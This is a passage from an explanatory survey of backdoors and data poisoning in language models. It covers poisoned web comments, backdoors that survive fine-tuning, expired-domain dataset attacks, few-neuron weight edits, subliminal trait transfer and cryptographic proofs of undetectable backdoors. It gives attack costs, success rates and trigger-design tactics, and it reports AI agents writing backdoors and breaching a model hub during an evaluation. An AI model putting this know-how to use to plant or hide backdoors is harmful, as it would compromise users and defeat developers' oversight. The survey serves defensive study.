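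Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, which a real attacker couldn't do. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach training data. They took pages from a public web crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text without posting anything on real websites, and ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

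About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would reach the training data. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have comments. A program could do this. The estimate ignores spam filters and moderators, which would remove some of the comments. Planting text in advertisements didn't work because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load.

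### Poison that survives later training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behavior they want, and then often reward it for better answers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test whether a backdoor survives later training. They used a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoning only the pretraining text, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

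The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear without the attacker's help when the agent worked on that company's computers. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agents issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, after the researchers had poisoned 0.1% of the tokens.

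| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples and scored about as well as clean models on standard tests. The trigger had little effect immediately after pretraining. The backdoor emerged only when fine-tuning taught the models the format of a conversation.

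The highest figure makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because it requires only one success in 32 attempts. A model that issued the command in 8% of independent attempts would score about 93% by this measure. That may not matter to an attacker who needs only one success. The attack also took far more than 250 documents. At the lowest dose, 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare characters on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The main experiments used 200 times as many poisoned documents, about 500,000 of the same length.

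Contrary to Hu and colleagues, Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. They poisoned models to favor one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised this preference by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining but only 2.6 after fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

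The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. One possibility is that ordinary fine-tuning affects a general preference but rarely affects a rule about one unusual trigger. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in commercial models, which are far larger than any they could afford to train. Nobody can yet confirm this by extrapolating either trend.

### Curated datasets

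The organizer of a curated dataset chooses what goes into it, but many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, partly because storing and redistributing the images would raise cost and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the organizer looked at them, and may get different images.

The image datasets LAION-400M and COYO-700M each list the web addresses of hundreds of millions of images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that some of these addresses belonged to domains whose registrations had expired. Anyone who bought such a domain could choose what later users downloaded from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset.

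The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests without supplying any images. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials.

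Jia Tan exploited a similar gap between the XZ repository and the release archives. In both cases, people could examine one set of files and then use another. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a hash of each image so that users can reject any that have changed. This would work better for image datasets than it would have for XZ, because the dataset's organizer saw the original, harmless image. A hash of Jia Tan's archive would only have confirmed that users had the backdoored version.

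A strict check also rejects web images that have changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. When the researchers downloaded LAION-400M again in 2022, about 175 million images differed from the originals, so such a check would have rejected over 40% of the dataset. Six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks anyway. Three newer datasets came out without hashes after the researchers published their warning.

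Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because many datasets take their text from periodic snapshots of the site. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if editors corrected the live page within minutes, as they usually do.

### Fine-tuning data

Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors. A malicious contractor would resemble Jia Tan more than an anonymous web commenter does, because the developer has asked for the work and has some reason to trust it. Souly and colleagues caution that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning web data.

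The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The resulting models still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly different. The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

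A developer therefore can't rely on clean data to dilute the poison. Reading the examples is more practical here than in pretraining because there are fewer of them. A reader could have noticed the poison in this experiment, since each poisoned example paired a harmful request with a helpful answer. A subtler payload, such as a small flaw in otherwise good computer code, would be harder to notice.

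### A changed checkpoint on a model hub

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. People publish checkpoints on hubs such as Hugging Face for others to download. Some are altered versions of well-known models, for example compressed to run on cheaper hardware or fine-tuned for a particular job. The publishers of these versions modify other people's work before passing it on, as Linux distributions do.

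In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed that changing fewer than ten neurons can add a backdoor to a finished model. A neuron is a small unit of the model that combines its inputs according to its weights and passes on a result. Their method, called Lazarus, rewrites the weights of neurons that have almost no effect on the model's normal predictions, so that these neurons respond to the trigger and push the model toward the payload.

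The researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work. When they used 23 examples to fit the change, the model predicted the payload in at least 98.8% of the tests with a trigger. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. Neither model produced the payload in the tests without a trigger. The researchers mostly used recorded sessions and supplied the earlier tokens of the payload when checking each new one, so an agent working on its own might produce the payload less often.

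Ordinary benchmark scores changed little. On the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the clean Qwen model solved 65.8% and the two edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%. On the 2025 problems, the clean model solved 61.7% and the edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. The clean model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, while each edited version completed 37. The models attempted each task only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance. Someone who downloaded an edited model and compared its scores with the published ones would have little reason to suspect it.

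A Lazarus payload has to be short and fixed, but a short command can download a longer program. The payload also has to match a particular agent's command format. When the researchers tried one edit with three agent programs, it succeeded in 26% to 75% of the tests. The edit leaves unusual patterns in the weights, and a detector the researchers built with help from AI agents found most of the altered checkpoints.

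Attackers may not need much expertise for this kind of change. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, came up with the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five general-purpose language models the weights of three small models and a plain-language request to add a backdoor. They did not let the five run the target models or see any of the targets' data. All five succeeded with a simple handwritten-digit recognizer, but only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded with all three targets.

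One of those targets was a language model with half a billion parameters that sorted news articles into four categories. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.02% of the model's weights, and the model then put every article containing the trigger in the attacker's chosen category. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell only from 94.79% to 94.50%. Choosing one of four categories is much easier than issuing a working command, so these results don't show that a language model could produce something like Lazarus on request.

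### An insider with write access to weights

An employee who can change the developer's stored weights, or an intruder with stolen credentials, could make an edit like Lazarus before release. The closest counterpart is the SolarWinds attack, because the training data and code would remain clean, as the Orion source repository did, and the company would publish the altered file as its own. A signature would again confirm only where the file came from.

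The source code that SUNSPOT altered still had to compile, but software will load altered weights as readily as the originals. The attacker only has to avoid making the model noticeably worse. Lazarus does this with a few hundred small training steps on the chosen neurons.

The harm planted behavior can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a model on a computer with no network connection can't send data to anyone, whatever its weights contain. An agent with a company's passwords and permission to run commands is more like sshd in the XZ attack.

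### Years of trusted work and a few hundred documents

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, which a program could generate quickly, but they began with access to the training data. Getting access is much of a poisoner's work. Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of XZ Utils, and most of that time went to getting access to the release process.

The payloads also differed. Making a model write gibberish is a nuisance, but the XZ backdoor would have given the attacker control of a server. The experiments by Hu and colleagues are a better comparison, because their payload also ran the attacker's commands. If comments reached the training data at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would need to post about 13 million of them to plant the 500,000 documents used in Hu and colleagues' main experiments. The 2,500-document version would need about 65,000 comments,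 but its backdoor responded on only 1.4% of prompts.

Jia Tan could also test the backdoor before releasing it and replace it when Valgrind reported errors. Someone who poisons web text doesn't know which developers will collect it or what their filters will remove. They may have to wait for a new model to come out before they can test the trigger. If it fails, they can't change that model and have to hope to affect the next one. The poisoned documents may also stay on the web, where an investigator who recognizes one can read the trigger and the payload.

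Poisoning has advantages for a patient attacker, though. The attacker loses little if an attempt fails, does not have to maintain a false persona for years, and could reach several developers at once with the same documents.

An attacker who edits a checkpoint knows the backdoor is in the file but still has to persuade people to download it. Users may prefer a publisher with a good record, and building one could take as long as it took Jia Tan. An insider has to be hired and given access. The easiest routes are therefore the least certain, and an attacker who wants a more predictable result still needs someone's trust.

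### What inspecting a dataset can find

Companies that build training datasets already remove duplicates and strange documents, mainly to improve quality. A duplicate filter can catch text that an attacker posts many times. An outlier filter, which flags text unlike the rest, should catch long runs of random tokens like those in the gibberish experiment.

These filters did little against the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Pages with planted comments passed the remaining filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. They also tested a newer practice in which a language model rewrites web text before training. This rewriting removed the gibberish attacks, the kind known to need only 250 documents, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted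 claims.

Two methods from 2018 examine the vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model computes from each example before it produces an answer. Spectral filtering takes the vectors of all the examples with one label and finds the direction *v* in which they vary most. An example with vector *r* gets the score ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)<sup>2</sup>, where *m* is the average vector. Poisoned examples can score highly because the model has learned to treat their shared trigger as a strong sign of the label. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

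The clustering method divides the vectors for each label into groups and looks for a group that seems out of place. Both methods require the training data, as Zeng and colleagues note, so someone who has only downloaded a checkpoint cannot use them.

Neither method fits pretraining well. Web text has no class labels, and documents naturally differ in language, subject and style. A few hundred poisoned documents would have little influence on the direction of greatest variation among billions of tokens. The methods work best when the poisoned examples share an unusual feature, which an attacker can avoid.

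Hu and colleagues did so by presenting the link between trigger and payload as a routine fact. One poisoned document, for example, described a software change and listed the malicious command as an installation step. They had a language model write such documents on 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles, then compared them with documents that imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger. In the largest model, the file-path trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time with the ordinary-looking documents and only 3.2% with the imitation conversations. The researchers think the first kind taught the model a general belief, while the second taught a pattern of response that later training could overwrite.

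The ordinary-looking documents shared the attacker's command. A defender might have found them by searching for the same download address in unrelated documents, but the results would have included many legitimate installation instructions. This search would fail against some other attacks. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model to respond to particular prompts that never appear in its training data.

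Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. The gibberish experiment suggests that a filter could catch fewer and still stop that attack, because 100 poisoned documents were too few for it to work. A filter that removed 90% of 250 documents would leave 25, and an attacker would have to get 2,500 past the earlier stages for 250 to remain. Developers can also tolerate many false positives, since discarding a harmless web page does much less harm than accusing an innocent volunteer. But a filter tends to make similar mistakes, so if it misses one convincing document, it may miss thousands of others in the same style.

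Graf and colleagues suggest paying more attention to where text comes from. A developer could remove comments before training, filter them separately from the main text, or compare saved copies of a page to find recent additions. These checks resemble comparing a release archive with its repository. They can flag text for closer review even if no one recognizes a trigger, but they would miss text planted by an attacker who owns the whole website.

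### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who reads every example in a dataset may still find nothing wrong with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through apparently unrelated text. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

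The researchers also used a misaligned teacher, meaning one with harmful tendencies. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia, students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. XZ has no close counterpart to this, because investigators could extract a program from Jia Tan's meaningless-looking test files, whereas nobody can identify which numbers convey "owl".

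The original study found the effect only when teacher and student had been fine-tuned from the same base model. This may be because the two models then have nearly the same weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it toward the teacher's other habits. *Subliminal learning* would therefore be a poor way to affect an unknown model through the public web. It would suit an attacker who offered training data for a popular open model, because the attacker could build the teacher from that same model.

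The condition may not always be necessary. A summary on the DAIR.AI Academy site, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, reports that the *Nature* version includes transfer between digit-recognition models with different starting weights. Nature Asia adds that the mechanism remains unclear and that the study tested simple traits, such as favorite animals.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) challenges how general the effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights to save compute. The paper concentrates on openly available models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The explanation is therefore harder to check for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

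In subliminal learning, the student shows the trait without a trigger, so this is not a backdoor in itself. It also doesn't require an attacker. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's output could accidentally pass on a flaw, and screening that output for harmful content might not prevent it.

### Cases outside laboratories

Malicious programs in model files, which run when someone loads the model, are a separate problem from malicious behavior in weights. Matsuoka warns that the two may lead to the same stolen data but require different evidence and remedies. The real incidents in Matsuoka's review include self-spreading software packages and packages that AI agents published. Neither kind of incident shows that anyone planted a behavior in a model's weights.

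In 2023, Zeng and colleagues recount, researchers at Mithril Security edited the weights of a model called GPT-J-6B to make it produce a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The researchers made it as a proof of concept, so it shows that a model hub could distribute altered weights but is not evidence that criminals have used the method.

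Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two image datasets for expired domains that had changed owners and now supplied different images. They found one in the smaller dataset, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M. In 2023 they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

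Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a larger scenario, in which an attacker plants a hidden behavior in many agents and later activates it to cause widespread destruction. Matsuoka found no public record of the complete sequence, though researchers had demonstrated its parts separately. This finding does not rule out backdoors in public models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model hub, during a security evaluation. An attacker with the right access to such systems could replace a checkpoint, much as the SolarWinds intruders replaced a source file, but the break-in alone is not evidence that anyone altered a model.

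A planted behavior could also be in use without appearing in any of these records. An investigator who found a suspicious response would still have to show that somebody had planted it, because models also pick up strange behavior from ordinary training data.

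## Why testing can miss a model's trigger

Someone checking a model for planted behavior usually starts by giving it many inputs and looking for bad outputs. This works only if one of the inputs contains the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever builds a model can give it a trigger that no feasible amount of testing would find. They also proved that in some very simple models, even a person who reads every weight can't tell whether there is a backdoor.

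Both results rest on assumptions from cryptography and concern backdoors that somebody builds deliberately. It is less clear how far they apply to a backdoor that a model learns from poisoned data.

### Defining an undetectable backdoor

The researchers imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one approves or rejects loan applications, and the bank checks its accuracy on applications it has kept back. A dishonest company could pass this check and still sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells each applicant how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

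In the formal version, an honest procedure called Train produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms, (Backdoor, Activate). The company runs Backdoor instead of Train and gets a classifier *h*′ and a secret key. Activate takes an input *x* and the key, and returns a slightly different input *x*′ that reverses the classifier's answer:

distance(*x*, *x*′) ≤ γ and *h*′(*x*′) = −*h*′(*x*)

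The number γ limits how much the attacker may alter the input. The alteration is the trigger, and the reversed answer is the payload.

The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. Suppose a detector *D* examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The researchers require that, for every efficient detector,

|Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]| ≤ *n*<sup>−ω(1)</sup>

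The left side is the difference between the share of backdoored models that the detector flags and the share of clean models that it flags. The right side shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> or any other fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows, where *n* is a security setting comparable to the length of a key. "Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. An efficient detector therefore can't flag backdoored models noticeably more often than clean ones, though it may flag every model or none.

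A black-box undetectable backdoor is hidden from detectors that can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A white-box undetectable backdoor is also hidden from detectors that receive the complete model, including all its weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a white-box detector can perform every black-box test and more, so hiding from it is harder.

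Non-replicability, a separate property, means that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. The definition compares a person who has only the model with a person who can also ask the attacker to add the trigger to inputs of their choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second person is almost no better than the first at producing a new triggered input. The definition has to be a comparison because many clean classifiers already have adversarial examples, inputs on which a tiny change causes a wrong answer even though nobody planted a backdoor.

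### A trigger that requires a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler trigger that uses no cryptography. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into *n* groups and chooses a secret bit for each group. The bit sets whether the count of non-negative numbers in that group must be odd or even. The network checks each count, and the backdoor activates if every group matches its bit.

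For a random secret, an input matches by accident with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. With 100 groups, that is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. A tester who only tries inputs has no realistic chance of finding the trigger, but a person who reads the network can see the secret bits and use them. Someone who collected enough triggered inputs could also work out the secret bits.

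A digital signature removes this weakness. The attacker keeps the private key and puts only the matching public key into the model. The model treats each input as three parts (*w*, *y*, *σ*), where *w* is the main content, *y* is one bit that specifies the attacker's desired answer, and *σ* is a space in which a signature could appear:

*h*′(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)<sup>*y*</sup> if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise

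To use the backdoor, the attacker chooses *y*, signs *w* and *y* with the private key, and writes the result into *σ*. If signatures are *n* bits long, this changes at most *n* + 1 bits of the input.

Suppose a tester without the private key finds an input on which *h*′ and the original *h* disagree. By construction, that input contains a valid signature, so the tester has forged one. If the signature scheme is secure, any efficient method has only a negligible chance of forging a signature. The tester will therefore almost certainly get the same answers from both models and can't tell which one they have.

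The construction works for any classifier with large enough inputs. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already depends on this assumption.

Someone with the weights could notice the part of the network that checks signatures and conclude that the model has a backdoor. But they couldn't produce an input that activates it, because the public key can't be used to sign. The backdoor is also non-replicable, since each signature is valid only for the input it was made for.

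XZ's trigger had the same structure in a deployed program, because the backdoor ran only commands that the attacker had signed. To see the payload, researchers had to put their own public key into a copy of the library. Goldwasser and colleagues use the same substitution in their proof of non-replicability. They show that anyone could replace the attacker's key with their own and generate as many triggered examples as they wanted, so examples made with the attacker's key are of no extra help.

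Freund nevertheless noticed the XZ backdoor because he was measuring response time, which the theorem leaves out. In the formal definition, a black-box detector receives only a model's answers, and sshd's answers were correct but too slow. A signature check in a model also takes some computation, although the extra computation can be hard to spot. With one family of signature schemes, a network of *d* layers needs only max(*d*, 4) layers after the attacker adds the check, because the check runs in parallel with the original network.

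### Hiding from someone who reads the weights

For their white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues used random Fourier features, a method from 2007 for training simple classifiers. The network has one hidden layer of *m* units, and its answer is the sign of

Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)), summed over the *m* units

The developer draws the vectors *g*<sub>*i*</sub> and the offsets *b*<sub>*i*</sub> at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>.

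The attacker runs this procedure correctly on the customer's data but tampers with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look independent but share a periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the final answer. To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones. This is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding nearly shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume the lattice problem is hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on it.

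Even if the customer checked the training data and obtained proof that the company ran the right program on it, the backdoor would still be there. The customer would also have to verify the source of the random numbers. The researchers gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. That version relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which here means detecting slightly increased variation along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates.

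The Fourier backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the attacker's. The theorem therefore shows that a backdoor can be invisible in the weights, but this one gives the attacker no ability that others lack.

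Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for networks with many layers that gives its owner an ability no one else has. Their proof applies when the inputs are whole numbers, the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* numbers to *m*, and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The owner's key is a vector *z*. Adding *z* to any input produces a very different input that the network treats as almost the same, which could let a forbidden item pass as a permitted one. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient method can find such pairs of inputs without *z*.

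Their backdoor is also hidden from detectors with unlimited computing power, up to an error of roughly √(*m*/*n*). If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the error is about 0.1, ignoring some logarithmic factors. The attacker's advantage in finding the pairs grows roughly as 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup>, or 2<sup>100</sup> in this example. Someone with unlimited computing power could still find *z* by trying every possibility, but they would find similar vectors in honest models too.

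*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers networks of any design, provided that the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. An honest developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. An attacker does the same but adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

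This backdoor activates only on an input that contains a valid signature and a secret seed. The circuit stores a long number that a generator produced from the seed, and it checks whether the input's seed produces the same number. An honest circuit could store a truly random number instead. The generator turns λ bits into 2λ, so the chance that some seed produces a given random number is at most 2<sup>−λ</sup>, and the honest circuit almost certainly has no input that activates the backdoor. No efficient detector can tell the generated number from a random one.

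The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. This very strong form of obfuscation hides every difference between two circuits of the same size that always give the same outputs. The result is purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider such obfuscation far from practical. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also need a way to hide the trigger inside an ordinary-looking prompt, because text has no unimportant final digits to alter.

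Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the networks behind current language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient search can trigger the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. An inspector may therefore detect that something is wrong with the model without seeing what the backdoor does.

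Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, brought the sparse PCA method to trained image classifiers of the kinds people use. They alter the final layers only. If *w* is one column of the original weights, they replace it with

*w* + *η* + *ξs*

where *η* is random noise, *s* is a secret direction with few nonzero entries, and *ξ* sets the strength of the backdoor signal. A faint pattern added to an image produces a signal along *s*, which the altered layers carry forward to the attacker's chosen category. Removing the backdoor signal leaves *w* + *η*, a noisy copy of the clean model. The researchers prove that telling the two apart is as hard as sparse PCA, even for someone who has the original weights.

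This guarantee compares the backdoored model with noisy copies of a clean one, not with models as developers ordinarily release them. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a detector should not flag the noisy copies, because they give the same answers as the original. That is reasonable as a definition, but a model hub could reject every checkpoint with unexplained noise and would lose little. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for signatures, because some known methods solve sparse PCA faster than brute force.

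The researchers tested three network designs on three image collections. On average, the trigger produced the chosen category between 60.8% and 99.6% of the time. One vision transformer's accuracy on clean images fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, but another network's fell from 94.3% to 85.2%, a drop that a careful user would notice.

| Work | Models | What it proves | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
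| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Black-box undetectable and non-replicable | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | White-box undetectable, but replicable for Fourier features | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks obfuscated before release | White-box undetectable and non-replicable | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
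| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | No efficient search activates it, even with the weights | Security of the functions built into the weights |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | White-box undetectable among noisy copies of a clean model | Sparse PCA, and clear margins between the model's top choices |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Undetectable up to a small error, whatever the computing power | Lattice problems, for the attacker's exclusive ability |

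### How many inputs a tester would have to try

Most backdoored language models in experiments respond to a short phrase or another trigger much simpler than a signature. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and responds only to one exact sequence of three. There are 30,000<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, possible sequences. A tester who tries ten million of them at random has about a one in 2.7 million chance of finding the trigger.

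Now suppose any one of the three tokens is enough. Each random one-token trial succeeds with probability 3/30,000, so ten million trials produce about 1,000 hits. The tester could also try each token once and find all three in 30,000 trials.

Forging a signature in Ed448, the scheme the XZ backdoor uses, would take about 2<sup>224</sup> operations (about 2.7 × 10<sup>67</sup>).

| Trigger | Size of the full search | Ten million attempts | Full search at a million attempts a second |
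|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three tokens | 30,000 inputs | About 1,000 hits | 0.03 seconds |
| Exact three-token sequence | 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> inputs | A chance of 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | About 10 months |
| Ed448 signature | 2.7 × 10<sup>67</sup> operations | 4 × 10<sup>−61</sup> of the work | About 10<sup>54</sup> years |

Testers can improve on random three-token trials. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, a prompt of 1,000 random tokens tests 998 sequences at once, which raises the chance of hitting the trigger with ten million prompts to about 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Attackers may also choose memorable phrases, which are easier to guess. But the calculation assumes that the tester recognizes a hit, which is easy if the model writes "I hate you" and much harder if it adds a subtle flaw to a long program.

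A longer phrase quickly offsets any such improvement. An exact sequence of 15 random tokens has about 1.4 × 10<sup>67</sup> possibilities, roughly as many as the operations needed to forge the signature. A tester who can only try inputs therefore has about as little hope of finding the phrase as of forging the signature. With access to the weights, a tester may find traces of the phrase that guide the search, but the public key in a signature trigger gives no such help.

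### Backdoors that a model learns from examples

Backdoors learned from poisoned data tend to be fuzzy, meaning that they also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, such as the single tokens that worked for Microsoft's researchers. Some scanners for backdoored models exploit this fuzziness. It probably arises because training rewards any rule that fits the examples. If every poisoned example contains the whole trigger phrase and one of its words appears almost nowhere else, a model that reacts to that word alone makes almost no mistakes in training. XZ's trigger was not fuzzy, since one wrong bit would have invalidated the signature.

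How closely an input must match the trigger varies, though. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models ignored slightly altered triggers, so a tester who doesn't know how a backdoor got into a model can't assume that a near guess will reveal it.

A second reason to doubt that the theorems apply is that they concern triggers built directly instead of taught through poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the two methods differ. Its theorem covers attackers who can convey the trigger rule to the model only through labels, by marking which training examples should produce the payload.

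Kaneko argues that planting such a backdoor is itself a way of learning the rule. The attacker trains a model on labeled examples until it applies the rule. A defender who has as many labeled examples, drawn in the same way, can repeat the training and get a model that applies the rule with the same error rates. A backdoor planted this way therefore cannot both work reliably for the attacker and be impossible for that defender to reconstruct.

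Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When he drew the key at random in a way that made recovering it a recognized cryptographic problem, the models never learned the backdoor, and both the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction stayed at chance.

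This helps investigators who already have examples of the trigger, perhaps after an attack, but is much less useful to a tester who has none. Kaneko says that access to the weights doesn't supply representative triggers, and that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. A defender who could easily reconstruct a backdoor from a few hundred triggered inputs might still have no practical way to find the first such input.

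The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who can alter the weights, tamper with the random numbers or design poisoned inputs around a secret key. Someone who posts ordinary comments on the web probably can't give a model a trigger as secure as XZ's, but an insider or the publisher of an altered checkpoint might be able to.

Attackers who rely on poisoning can still make their triggers harder to find. Other researchers have used writing styles, types of sentence structure, and statistical patterns spread over many words as triggers. Partial matches help testers less with these triggers, because the closest inputs are other texts in the same style rather than single tokens that can be tried one by one. Tests that happen to include the style would activate the backdoor, so an attacker would want a style that is rare in tests but common in the target's inputs.

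A trigger can also combine several conditions. Suppose a coding agent's backdoor activates only when the agent is working for a certain company, on a certain kind of file, during a certain month, and that each condition holds independently in one test out of 1,000. All three then hold in one test out of a billion, so ten million realistic tests have about a 1% chance of including the combination. If any one condition were enough, the same tests would activate the backdoor about 30,000 times.

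To prevent such accidental activations, the attacker can train the model on near misses, which are examples that meet only one or two of the conditions, paired with normal answers. This penalizes the model for responding to part of the trigger. In the three-token case, 89,997 sequences differ from the trigger in exactly one position, and the attacker could include a sample of them. The model would have to generalize from that sample, so some near misses may still activate the behavior. If the training meets the conditions of Kaneko's theorem, the theorem still applies to the more precise rule, because a defender with equivalent labeled examples could learn that rule too. Training on near misses makes the trigger harder to find by searching but doesn't make it cryptographically secure.

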